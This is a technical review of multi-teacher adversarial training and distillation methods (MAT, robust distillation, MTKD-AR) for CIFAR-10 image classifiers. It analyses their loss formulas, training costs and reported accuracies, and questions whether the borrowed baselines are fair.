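- **MAT-MSD** uses a single attacked image, v, from multi steepest descent, which can switch perturbation type at every step. All the specialists provide labels for it: L₀ = (1 − w) · C(p₀(v), y) + (w/M) · Σₘ KL(pₘ(x) ‖ p₀(v)).

The total loss is L₀ + L₁ + … + L_M. The networks share no weights, so summing the losses affects training only where one network's loss includes another's prediction.

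### One minibatch, step by step

Liu and colleagues write out the algorithm for two networks. With three specialists and a generalist, the same procedure on a minibatch of 128 images goes as follows:

1. Attack each specialist with its own perturbation type, using its current weights. This gives u∞, u₂ and u₁.
2. Attack the generalist with all three types to get v∞, v₂ and v₁, or with MSD to get v.
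3. Run the specialists on the clean images and record their soft labels.
4. Run every network on its own attacked images and compute the four losses.
5. Add the losses and update the weights of all four networks.

This example reuses the image from the previous section, on which the generalist had losses of 1.2, 0.6 and 2.1 under the l∞, l2 and l1 attacks, but now treats these as boosted cross-entropy losses. The divergences from the matching specialists are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, and w is 0.5. All these numbers are illustrative.

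| | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Divergence from the matching specialist | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Combined loss | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

MAT-AVG trains on the mean of the combined losses, (0.8 + 0.4 + 1.5)/3 = 0.9. MAT-MAX trains only on the combined loss for the l1 attack, 1.5, because that attack has the highest classification loss.

MAT-MAX picks the attack by classification loss alone, so it does not always train on the attack with the highest combined loss. Suppose the l∞ specialist mislabels the clean image and its divergence from the generalist is 2.6 instead of 0.4. The combined l∞ loss rises to 1.9, above the 1.5 for l1, but MAT-MAX still picks l1. This seems sensible, since a large classification loss always means the generalist is doing badly on the true label, while the divergence can be large because the specialist is wrong.

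For experiments with two networks and l∞ attacks only, Liu and colleagues tested several values of the weight w on a held-out 20% of the training images. Robust accuracy generally rose with w at first, then dropped rapidly once the true labels counted for too little. They chose 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 0.45 for CIFAR-100, but they do not state the value for the experiments with several perturbation types.

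### What a label for the clean image can teach

The specialists label the clean image, even though the generalist has to classify an attacked one. Liu and colleagues explain that an attacked image might fool the specialist too, and the generalist would then learn from a wrong label.

*Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021) partly supports this worry. It reports that a fixed robust teacher became less accurate on images crafted to attack its student as distillation went on, because those attacks became harder. The specialists in MAT keep training, so their accuracy on images crafted to attack the generalist need not fall in the same way.

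Other researchers accept the risk. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024) describes a method called AdaAD, in which the attack takes into account the disagreement between teacher and student, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on the attacked images. The student therefore gets a label for the exact image it is training on, unlike in MAT, where the label comes from the clean image.

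The l1 specialist gives the generalist target probabilities, but no direct information about which image features survive an l1 attack. If the specialist gives a clean photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for truck, the generalist has to produce roughly those probabilities after an l1 attack has changed a few colour values drastically. It has to find the features that survive the attack by training on its own attacked images, as it would under plain AVG or MAX.

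The soft label also has a limited effect on the target, because it is combined with the true label. With ordinary cross-entropy in place of C, the two parts of Gₘ would have the same gradient as training on one blended label, with weight 1 − w on the true label and w on the soft label. At w = 0.5, blending halves any difference between the specialists' soft labels. The cat's blended label is 0.90 for cat, 0.075 for dog and 0.025 for truck. If the l∞ specialist had instead given 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, its blended label would be 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05.

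Even so, the labels could carry information specific to each attack. A specialist's weights depend on the attacks it trained on, so the probabilities it assigns to a clean image may reflect those attacks. For instance, if l1 attacks make a classifier mistake cats for dogs more easily than for trucks, the l1 specialist might give "dog" a higher probability even on an unattacked cat image. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that soft labels encode information about a peer's decision boundary (where its answer changes from one class to another) and about the adversarial examples that fool it. That is possible, but the labels would carry this information only indirectly.

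A simpler explanation is that the KL term helps because it makes the generalist's predictions on attacked images less extreme and closer to a sensible prediction on the clean image. Wang, Zou and colleagues' training method has a very similar term, but the clean prediction comes from the same network rather than a teacher. They give the term more weight on images where that network assigns the correct class a low probability. If this consistency explains most of MAT's benefit, it would matter little which specialist supplies the label.

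An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing which specialist labels which attack, so that, for example, the l1 specialist labels images under l∞ attack. If the generalist did just as well, matching each specialist to its own attack would be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues' 2021 experiments do not include this comparison.

The quality of the labels is also a concern, because none of the losses compares a prediction on a clean image with the true label. The specialists learn to classify clean images only indirectly, by training on attacked ones.

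### Learning from one specialist or from all of them

MAT-AVG uses every specialist's label on every image. With three perturbation types, each divergence has a weight of w/3, or about 0.17 in the example. MAT-MAX gives the l1 specialist's divergence the full weight of 0.5 and ignores the l∞ and l2 specialists for that image. MAT-MAX therefore selects one teacher as well as one attack for each image. If l1 attacks are the worst for most images, the generalist will learn mainly from the l1 specialist and little from the others, even if their labels are better.

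Under the l1 attack, the l1 specialist is presumably the most relevant teacher, and using only its label avoids mixing in labels from networks that never trained on l1 changes. But hidden gradients can lead MAX to choose the wrong attack, so they can also lead MAT-MAX to choose the wrong teacher.

MAT-MSD drops the pairing between attack and specialist. Its final perturbation might lie in the l∞ ball, but the l2 and l1 specialists still have equal say. Because all three divergences involve the same generalist prediction, p₀(v), they can be rewritten as

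(1/M) · Σₘ KL(pₘ(x) ‖ p₀(v)) = KL(p̄(x) ‖ p₀(v)) + a term that does not depend on the generalist

where p̄(x) is the mean of the specialists' soft labels. If the specialists give "dog" probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the generalist learns exactly as if a single teacher had said 0.10. It has no way to learn that the specialists disagreed. MAT-AVG keeps their labels apart, because each one applies to a differently attacked image.

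Zhang and colleagues found that averaging several peers into one teacher worked worse than using a separate divergence for each peer. They suggested that averaging made the labels more peaked at the correct class. But by the identity above, both versions give the student the same gradient when the peers' predictions are held fixed, so something else, perhaps variation between runs, probably caused the difference.

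### What the specialists learn from their peers

The specialists in MAT also learn from each other. The l∞ specialist never trains on l1 perturbations, but its output on an l∞-perturbed image must match the l1 specialist's label for the clean image. Liu and colleagues expect this to create a feedback loop in which each network becomes a better teacher as its peers improve.

The evidence for mutual training comes from two networks that both trained against l∞ attacks. Robust accuracy was higher when the two trained together than when one finished training first and then taught the other. The comparison did not include specialists in different perturbation types, which might teach one another less effectively.

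Some later methods also use a teacher that changes. According to *CARD* (2026), PeerAiD trains a tutor network alongside the student, and CIARD keeps updating a robust teacher during the student's training. CARD freezes the student after a first round of distillation, uses the student's feedback to refine the teacher, and then trains the same student further with the improved teacher.

The MAT equations leave two details open. The first is whether each specialist's peers include the generalist. The sum in the specialist loss is printed without a starting index, so it could start at the generalist (n = 0) or at the first specialist (n = 1). The divisor M suggests that the generalist is included. With three perturbation types, each peer has weight w/3, so the weights add up to w if the generalist is one of three peers, but only to 2w/3 if the other two specialists are the only peers. Including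 the generalist would also match Zhang and colleagues, who divide by the number of peers. The abstract of the 2022 journal version doesn't resolve this, since it mentions only that the generalist learns from the specialists.

If the generalist is a peer, the l1 specialist can influence the l∞ specialist both directly and through the generalist. This could spread useful information, but it could also make the specialists more alike, which would defeat part of the purpose of having several.

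It is also unclear whether training moves the teacher's prediction towards the student's. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm it does not, because each network's update uses only its own loss and treats its peer's prediction as a constant. Liu and colleagues' algorithm updates each network on the gradient of the total loss, which includes terms in which that network is the teacher, and no step holds the teacher's prediction fixed. Read literally, the algorithm moves the teacher's and student's predictions towards each other.

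The size of this pull follows from the KL formula. For a teacher's probabilities p and a student's probabilities q, the gradients with respect to the logit of class i are

student: qᵢ − pᵢ  teacher: pᵢ · (ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL(p‖q))

Suppose a two-class problem in which a specialist assigns a probability of 0.9 to "cat" for a clean cat image, and the generalist assigns 0.5 for the attacked version. The KL divergence is 0.37. Its gradient is −0.4 for the generalist's cat logit, so the update raises that logit, and about +0.2 for the specialist's, so the update lowers it. The update therefore reduces the specialist's confidence on a clean image it had classified correctly.

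Treating the soft labels as constants would remove this effect, so two implementations that both follow the printed losses could train noticeably different networks. The effect might help by discouraging overconfident teachers, but it could also harm clean accuracy, because the true labels affect clean predictions only indirectly.

### The cost of training four networks

Nearly all the computation goes into the attacks. Liu and colleagues use 40 steps for the l∞ attack and 50 each for l2 and l1, so attacking the specialists takes 140 gradient computations per image. The generalist needs its own attacks because a perturbation crafted against a specialist may not fool it. Under MAT-AVG or MAT-MAX, these attacks take another 140 gradient computations per image. Liu and colleagues do not give a step count for MSD, so the last row of the table assumes 50.

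| Training | Steps to attack the specialists | Steps to attack the generalist | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG or MAX, no teachers | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| MAT-AVG or MAT-MAX | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| MAT-MSD | 140 | 50 | 190 |

With the same attack settings, adding specialists doubles the number of attack steps in AVG and MAX. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which makes 391 minibatches of up to 128. Over the 120 epochs that Liu and colleagues used, a MAT-AVG or MAT-MAX run therefore needs about 13 million attack steps, each on a whole minibatch. The soft labels add very little computation by comparison, since each takes one run of a specialist on the clean image.

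Training need not take twice as long, though, if there are enough processors. The attacks on different networks do not depend on one another, so each network can run on its own device. Zhang and colleagues point out that the devices only need to exchange the networks' probabilities, or 1,280 numbers per network for a CIFAR-10 minibatch. If gradients also flow into the teachers, the devices have to send those back too. The slowest part of each update would be the generalist's 140 attack steps, which AVG and MAX also require.

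MAT trains its specialists online, so producing a generalist with each of the three methods requires training three sets of specialists rather than reusing one.

After training, the trainer can discard the specialists and deploy only the generalist. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with several perturbation types, the generalist is a ResNet-18, so it needs no more computation to classify an image than a ResNet-18 trained without teachers.

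## Mutual adversarial training: what the CIFAR-10 experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested all three versions of MAT on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 networks and the usual radii of 0.03 for l∞, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. Every version beat its counterpart without teachers on clean images and under all three perturbation types, but the gains in union accuracy ranged from 0.7 points for MSD to 13.1 points for MAX. The networks without teachers came from Maini and colleagues, who had trained them differently, so the teachers are only one of several possible causes of the gains.

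### The scores with and without teachers

The l∞ tests used FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum. The l1 tests used PGD, the Pointwise Attack and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels fully black or white. The l2 tests used seven attacks, including PGD, Gaussian noise and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each attack ran from ten random starting points.

| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Average robust | Union |
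|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 15.6% |
| l2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| l1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| MAX, no teachers | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% |
| MAT-MAX | 84.5% | 51.1% | 67.0% | 54.0% | 57.4% | 48.0% |
| AVG, no teachers | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
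| MAT-AVG | 86.0% | 47.3% | 68.9% | 60.0% | 58.7% | 45.9% |
| MSD, no teachers | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 55.1% | 47.0% |
| MAT-MSD | 84.2% | 48.8% | 67.6% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 47.7% |

Without teachers, AVG beats MAX on clean accuracy (84.6% against 81.0%), average robust accuracy (53.8% against 48.7%) and union accuracy (40.6% against 34.9%). With teachers, AVG is still ahead on clean accuracy (86.0% against 84.5%) and average robust accuracy (58.7% against 57.4%), but MAX has higher union accuracy (48.0% against 45.9%).

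Most of this reversal comes from accuracy under l1 attacks. MAX without teachers was weakest under l1, where its 39.4% accuracy capped its union accuracy. MAT-MAX scores 54.0% under l1, so its weakest attack type becomes l∞, as it already was for AVG and MSD. Under l∞, MAT-MAX scores 51.1% and MAT-AVG 47.3%, a lead of 3.8 points. MAT-MAX's lead in union accuracy is a little over half as large.

MSD gained much less. Its union accuracy rose from 47.0% to 47.7%, although its clean accuracy rose by 3.1 points and its average robust accuracy by 2.1. The largest gap in union accuracy between any two of the three methods was 12.1 points without teachers and 2.1 points with them.

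### How many images the gaps represent

Liu and colleagues refer to Maini and colleagues for the details of the tests, and Maini and colleagues attacked only the first 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Liu and colleagues probably did the same, since their scores for several perturbation types have one decimal place, the most that 1,000 images can give, while their scores for l∞ alone have two.

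With 1,000 images, a score near 47% has a standard error of √(0.47 × 0.53 / 1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The gap between MAT-MAX and MAT-AVG is 2.1 points, or 21 images. If the two networks had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points, slightly more than the gap.

The standard error of the gap is smaller when both networks are tested on the same images, because images that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the gap. It is 1.0 point if exactly one network is right on 10% of the images, and 1.4 points if that share is 20%. Under these assumptions, MAT-MAX's lead over MAT-AVG is between 1.5 and 2.1 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. MSD's gain of 0.7 points amounts to seven images and could easily be chance. MAX's gain of 13.1 points is far too large to come from the choice of test images.

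Results also vary from one training run to the next, and Liu and colleagues report one result per method. Croce and Hein trained the same kind of network without teachers, three times each with AVG, MAX and MSD, and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.8 points in union accuracy. If MAT varies as much, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about one point from training variation alone.

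### The explanation for MAX's gain

Liu and colleagues suggest that MAX without teachers may converge to a poor solution that fails to balance robustness to the different attacks. They think the specialists' soft labels give the generalist information about the best decision boundary for each perturbation type, which helps it find a better balance.

There is some evidence that MAX had found a poor solution. Maini and colleagues' MAX network scored 39.5% against their l1 PGD attack and 39.4% against all the l1 attacks together, so hidden gradients, which had caused trouble on MNIST, do not explain its weakness under l1. PGD could find the harmful l1 changes, and MAX trained with that kind of attack, but the network still resisted them poorly.

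No experiment tests whether the soft labels supply the missing balance, and a measurement by Croce and Hein gives a reason to doubt that they do. During MAX training without teachers, they recorded which attack reached the highest loss on each image. The l∞ attack did so three to four times as often as the l1 attack, and the l2 attack almost never did.

In MAT-MAX, the worst attack also determines which teacher is used. If the same pattern held there, the l∞ specialist would have supplied at least three quarters of the labels and the l2 specialist hardly any. The generalist would then have learned very little about the l2 specialist's decision boundary. However, its l2 accuracy was 5.3 points higher than with MAX without teachers.

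A simpler explanation for the l2 gain is that better resistance to l1 and l∞ attacks may have raised MAT-MAX's l2 accuracy without any help from an l2 specialist. Croce and Hein point out that a linear classifier that resists all changes within the l1 and l∞ limits must also resist l2 changes of up to about 0.62, which is more than the l2 limit of 0.5. Deep networks are not linear, but the result seems to hold approximately for them. Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 trained only on l1 and l∞ attacks scored 66.4% under l2, about the same as the 66.0% for their MAX network.

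### Borrowed baselines

Maini and colleagues supplied all six networks without MAT in the table above. Their training differed from Liu and colleagues' in several ways besides the teachers.

| Setting | Maini and colleagues' networks | MAT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 50 epochs, with MAX stopped at 45 | 120 epochs |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0035 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
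| Classification loss | No margin term described | Boosted cross-entropy |
| l2 radius during training | 0.3 for MAX and AVG, 0.5 for MSD | 0.5 |
| Step size of the l1 attack | 1.0 | 0.05 |

MAT used seven times as much weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and can reduce overfitting. Maini and colleagues chose the smaller l2 radius to get the best MAX and AVG networks they could. Any of these differences, including the extra 70 epochs, could change robust accuracy.

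MSD was trained with the same new loss and schedule and gained only 0.7 points, so if the new settings help every method equally, they cannot explain all of the 13.1-point gain. Either the specialists help MAX far more than they help MSD, or the MAX network that Liu and colleagues borrowed was unusually weak.

Croce and Hein's experiments suggest that the baseline was weak. They retrained AVG and MAX without teachers, on the same schedule. They also took networks already trained against one perturbation type and trained them for three more epochs with each method. The ± figures show the standard deviation across runs.

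| Network and starting point | Clean, AVG | Clean, MAX | Average robust, AVG | Average robust, MAX | Union, AVG | Union, MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 84.6% | 80.4% | 53.8% | 53.4% | 40.1 ± 0.8% | 44.0 ± 0.7% |
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | 82.5% | 79.9% | 56.1% | 54.6% | 45.1 ± 1.1% | 47.4 ± 0.8% |
| ResNet-18, from an l∞ specialist | 84.2% | 82.2% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 40.6 ± 0.4% | 42.2 ± 0.6% |
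| ResNet-18, from an l2 specialist | 86.9% | 85.1% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 36.8 ± 0.4% | 40.0 ± 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, from an l1 specialist | 86.0% | 82.2% | 54.2% | 52.5% | 38.5 ± 0.5% | 41.5 ± 0.4% |

MAX has higher union accuracy than AVG in all five comparisons, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. AVG has higher clean accuracy in all five and higher average robust accuracy in four. MAT-MAX and MAT-AVG show the same pattern, so MAX does not need teachers to lead on union accuracy. The reversal in Liu and colleagues' results probably comes mainly from the weak MAX baseline.

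The MSD results fit this account too. Croce and Hein's retrained MSD network has a union accuracy of 43.9%, almost the same as MAX's 44.0%. MAT-MSD and MAT-MAX are also close, at 47.7% and 48.0%. AVG has the lowest union accuracy of the three, with or without teachers.

It is harder to tell how much the teachers improve the scores of all three methods. MAT-MAX scored 48.0%, 4.0 points above Croce and Hein's retrained MAX, but Croce and Hein tested with stronger attacks. Those attacks cut the score of Maini and colleagues' own MSD network from 47.0% to 41.4%, and would probably lower the MAT networks' scores too.

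The same figures show how much retraining alone can improve results. Croce and Hein's new MSD network, trained without a teacher, beat the original by 2.5 points under the same attacks. That is more than three times MSD's gain in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Liu and colleagues' 2021 results show that the complete MAT recipe produced better networks than the ones Maini and colleagues supplied, but not that the specialists were responsible. The results lack two runs that would help explain the improvement. A MAX network trained with Liu and colleagues' loss and schedule, but with w, the weight on the soft labels, set to zero, would isolate the effect of distillation. A MAT-MAX run in which the peers also train on all three attacks would isolate the effect of specialization.

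In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, the largest gain in union accuracy is 13.4 points instead of 13.1. Liu and colleagues also added experiments on mini-ImageNet, a more varied set of photographs, to that version.

### Evidence from l∞ attacks alone

Liu and colleagues ran more controlled experiments, but only with pairs of networks that train and test on l∞ attacks. These experiments include no specialists, so they can show whether two robust networks help each other, but not whether specialists can teach a generalist.

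Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of partner for a robust ResNet-18 student. The partner was either robust or natural (trained only on clean images), and it either trained alongside the student or finished training first and stayed fixed. They measured robust accuracy with a 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Students had high clean accuracy with a natural partner and high robust accuracy with a robust one. Robust accuracy was higher when the robust partner trained alongside the student than when it was fixed. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the feedback loop they expected between peers.

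The student's loss formula is the same with either robust partner, which makes this a fairer test than the comparison with borrowed baselines. But the online partner both changes during the student's training and learns from another network's soft labels, while the fixed partner trained only on true labels. A fixed teacher that had first gone through mutual training might have done just as well. Liu and colleagues did not test fixed specialists against several perturbation types.

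The paper's best evidence that soft labels help is that robust accuracy rose as w increased from low values. Since only w changed, the rise suggests that learning from a peer improved robustness to l∞ attacks. Robust accuracy was less sensitive to w on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The paper reports no similar comparison for robustness to multiple perturbation types.

Liu and colleagues also compared MAT with other methods that use a second network, and with Wang, Zou and colleagues' method, which uses only one network and is the source of the boosted cross-entropy loss. The table gives scores for ResNet-18 networks under the 100-step PGD attack.

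| Method | Second network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | None | 84.2% | 49.5% | 57.2% | 24.7% |
| Wang, Zou and colleagues' method | None | 83.1% | 53.5% | 54.4% | 31.9% |
| Adversarially robust distillation | Robust, fixed | 82.8% | 49.6% | 47.7% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial concurrent training | Natural, online | 84.3% | 53.7% | 60.7% | 27.3% |
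| MAT, first of the two networks | Robust, online | 81.2% | 57.2% | 56.1% | 32.0% |

A fixed robust teacher of the same size as the student gave almost no improvement over ordinary adversarial training. This agrees with the online-offline experiment, although these methods also use different losses.

A single network can achieve much of MAT's lead over ordinary adversarial training. Wang, Zou and colleagues' single-network method closes about half the gap on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-100. Maini and colleagues trained their networks without that method's boosted loss or consistency term, so the difference in loss function could also account for some of MAT's gains against several perturbation types.

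MAT's lead over ordinary adversarial training also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 it was 7.7 points under PGD but only 2.1 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, where MAT scored 51.5% and ordinary adversarial training 49.5%.

When trained against l∞ attacks alone, MAT lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.2% to 81.2%. But when trained against several attack types, all three MAT networks had clean accuracy 1.4 to 3.5 points higher than the borrowed baselines. This gain could come from learning from specialists, some of which face attacks that do less harm to clean accuracy. It could equally come from the longer training or the other changes in settings.

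### The missing scores for the l1 specialist

How much a generalist can learn from specialists depends on how good the specialists are, but Liu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of theirs. The closest substitutes are the three networks that Maini and colleagues trained on one perturbation type each. Their l1 network scored only 7.9% under l1 attack and only 73.3% on clean images.

This network resisted the l1 PGD attack used in its training, but the Pointwise Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 8.4%, and salt-and-pepper noise reduced it to 35.5%. Maini and colleagues' l2 network was much more accurate under l1 attacks, at 46.6%, although it never trained on them.

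Training with the l1 attack that Croce and Hein developed in *Mind the box* (2021) can avoid this failure. The attack accounts for the requirement that colour values stay between 0 and 1, and adjusts how many values it changes as it runs. Croce and Hein left how and why it helps to future work. In their later comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with this attack scored 59.5% under l1 attack and 85.9% on clean images.

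Liu and colleagues trained their l1 specialist with ordinary PGD, but their stated step size of 0.05 is ambiguous. If it is the total change per step, as in Maini and colleagues' attack, fifty steps can change the image by at most 2.5. The l1 limit is 12, so an attack starting from the clean image would be very weak. If each step instead changes 5 to 20 values by 0.05 each, it adds between 0.25 and 1, and fifty steps are enough to reach the limit.

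The l1 specialist may still have become robust, since it had the boosted loss, a longer schedule and soft labels from peers trained on other attacks. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on all three attack types scored between 39.4% and 54.0% under l1, so exposure to other attacks seems to help prevent the failure. Soft labels from the l∞ and l2 specialists might have a similar effect, though they provide much less information about an attack than training on it does.

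If MAT's l1 specialist was as weak as Maini and colleagues' l1 network, it was a poor teacher even on clean images, where the MAT generalists scored 84.2% to 86.0%. MAT-MAX's 14.6-point gain under l1 must have come mostly from something else, such as the loss or the schedule. If the specialist was strong, Liu and colleagues had made l1 training work with ordinary PGD, and their explanation of the gain becomes more plausible. The specialist's clean accuracy and its score under the Pointwise Attack would be enough to distinguish these cases.

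## Attack-specific teachers for a student trained on clean images

In MAT, the generalist learns from both attacked images and soft labels, so it is hard to tell how much the specialists contribute. Training only the teachers on attacked images takes less compute. The student then trains on clean images, so any robustness it gains must come from the teachers' soft labels.

### Inheriting robustness from one teacher

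Goldblum and colleagues tried this with a single teacher in 2019, alongside the method described earlier, which trains the student on attacked images. In the clean-image version, students trained on CIFAR-10 and copied the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 30, without true labels. The researchers tested them with a 20-step PGD attack with an l∞ radius of 8/255.

The table below includes MobileNetV2, a compact network with about a fifth as many weights as a ResNet-18. It also includes a teacher trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images.

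| Teacher | Teacher clean | Teacher robust | Student | Student clean | Student robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% | ResNet-18 | 94.92% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
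| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |

The first two rows confirm that distillation alone does not create robustness. When the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, though, the students kept 90% and 86% of its robust accuracy despite training only on clean images, so the premise holds in at least one case.

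Distillation on clean images fails badly in another case. The adversarially trained wide ResNet was slightly more robust than the ResNet-18, but its student scored only 5.46% under attack. Oddly, that student was also 8 points more accurate on clean images than its teacher. The wide ResNet may have fitted its training images so closely that its soft labels for them were almost the same as the true labels. The student would then have received something close to ordinary training. Goldblum and colleagues did not test this explanation.

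Their experiments with the loss fit the same explanation. They weighted the soft labels by α and the true labels by 1 − α, again with the ResNet-18 teacher and the MobileNetV2 student.

| Weight α | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.86% | 82.93% | 91.58% | 92.34% | 92.33% | 92.14% |
| Robust accuracy | 38.21% | 28.36% | 9.65% | 7.96% | 7.54% | 2.73% |

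Giving the true labels a weight of 1% lowered the student's robust accuracy by 10 points, and a weight of 5% lowered it by three quarters. Temperature mattered much less. Robust accuracy was 35.44% at a temperature of 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at every value tried from 10 to 100.

Randomly cropping and flipping the images also helped. Without these changes, robust accuracy was 32.05%, about 6 points lower. Each altered copy trains the student to match the teacher's output on another input. But adding images crafted to attack the teacher raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

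Students also inherit robustness less reliably on harder data. On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with only 1.30% robust accuracy and 25.54% clean accuracy.

Attacking the student during distillation worked better. With the same ResNet-18 teacher, a MobileNetV2 student reached 50.22% robust accuracy. Even with a non-robust teacher, a student trained on attacked images reached 44.61%, compared with 38.21% for a student trained on clean images with a robust teacher.

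Training the student on clean images is attractive mainly because it is fast. Distilling a MobileNetV2 took 5.13 hours on clean images and 41.06 hours with attacks. However, Goldblum and colleagues built a faster version of distillation with attacks that uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update. It took 5.15 hours and, with the TRADES teacher, reached 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 21.69% for distillation on clean images.

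### MTKD-AR: four teachers and a weighted average

Ullah, Zaidi and Munir extended the idea to several teachers in a July 2025 preprint, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*. They tested their method, MTKD-AR, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale images of clothing. They added CIFAR-10 in a 2026 workshop paper, *Trustworthy Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*.

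MTKD-AR has four teachers, all copies of one small convolutional network. Each trains against a different attack algorithm, with half its training data clean and half attacked:

- The first two use FGSM and PGD, described earlier.
- The third uses RFGSM, which makes a random change before taking a gradient step.
- The fourth uses FFGSM. The name usually refers to a single gradient step from a random point inside the ball, but Ullah and colleagues expand it differently and do not write out the update.

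All four algorithms normally search an l∞ ball. The two papers write the limit for a general norm, but their budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 make sense only for l∞. An l1 budget of 0.1 would let an attacker change one colour value by a tenth of its range, which could hardly cut an undefended network's accuracy from 85% to 13%, as PGD did here. Each teacher therefore specialises in an attack algorithm rather than a type of perturbation.

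For each clean image, let v be the student's logits and zᵢ those of teacher i. MTKD-AR computes the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and turns it into a weight:

sᵢ = v · zᵢ / (‖v‖ ‖zᵢ‖)

wᵢ = (1 + sᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 + sⱼ)

The weights add up to 1. The student then trains on a mixture of the true label and the weighted average of the teachers' soft labels:

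L = 0.7 · CE(q, y) + 0.3 · 5² · KL(Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ ‖ q)

CE is cross-entropy and q is the student's prediction. The KL term uses a temperature of 5, hence the usual factor of 5².

These weights will usually be close to uniform. Similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 give weights of 26.0%, 25.3%, 24.7% and 24.0%. If all four similarities are between 0.5 and 1, every weight is between 20% and 31%.

The weights measure how closely each teacher agrees with the student, which may itself be wrong. Ullah and colleagues describe them as a measure of how reliable each teacher is for a given image, but the formula does not use the true label. Suppose the student's logits for a photograph of a cat are 1 for cat, 2 for dog and −3 for truck. One teacher also favors dog, with logits of 1, 3 and −4, and another correctly favors cat, with 3, 1 and −4. If these are the only two teachers, the one that is wrong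 gets 51% of the weight.

The formula's second weakness is that the weights depend partly on an offset that has no effect on any prediction. Adding the same number to every logit leaves a network's probabilities unchanged but changes the cosine. If the correct teacher's logits were 13, 11 and 6 instead, its soft label would be identical, but its similarity to the student would fall from 0.89 to 0.25 and its weight from 49% to 39%. Subtracting each network's mean logit before computing the cosine would remove this problem.

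MAT-AVG and MAT-MAX pair each teacher with an attack on the generalist, whereas MTKD-AR uses no attacks while training the student. The teacher labels that MTKD-AR averages are therefore not tied to the attacks the teachers were trained against.

### MTKD-AR's scores on CIFAR-10

Ullah and colleagues compared uniform weights with the cosine weights and trained students with only one teacher each. All attacks had a budget of 0.1.

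| Student | Clean | FGSM | FFGSM | RFGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher, ordinary training | 84.72% | 15.82% | 24.91% | 11.73% | 13.08% |
| FGSM teacher only | 83.18% | 82.21% | 46.82% | 44.37% | 47.15% |
| FFGSM teacher only | 81.42% | 36.74% | 81.93% | 40.86% | 43.98% |
| RFGSM teacher only | 81.87% | 40.25% | 44.11% | 80.34% | 43.12% |
| PGD teacher only | 80.95% | 37.06% | 33.44% | 38.57% | 80.78% |
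| Four teachers, uniform weights | 82.70% | 81.93% | 82.56% | 81.0% | 81.29% |
| Four teachers, cosine weights | 83.91% | 83.80% | 84.47% | 82.12% | 82.76% |

Cosine weights beat uniform weights in every column, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Each was run only once, so the difference could come from variation between training runs. Clean accuracy also rose by 1.2 points, about as much as accuracy under attack, so the cosine weights may have slightly improved the classifier in general rather than helped it learn more robustness from its teachers.

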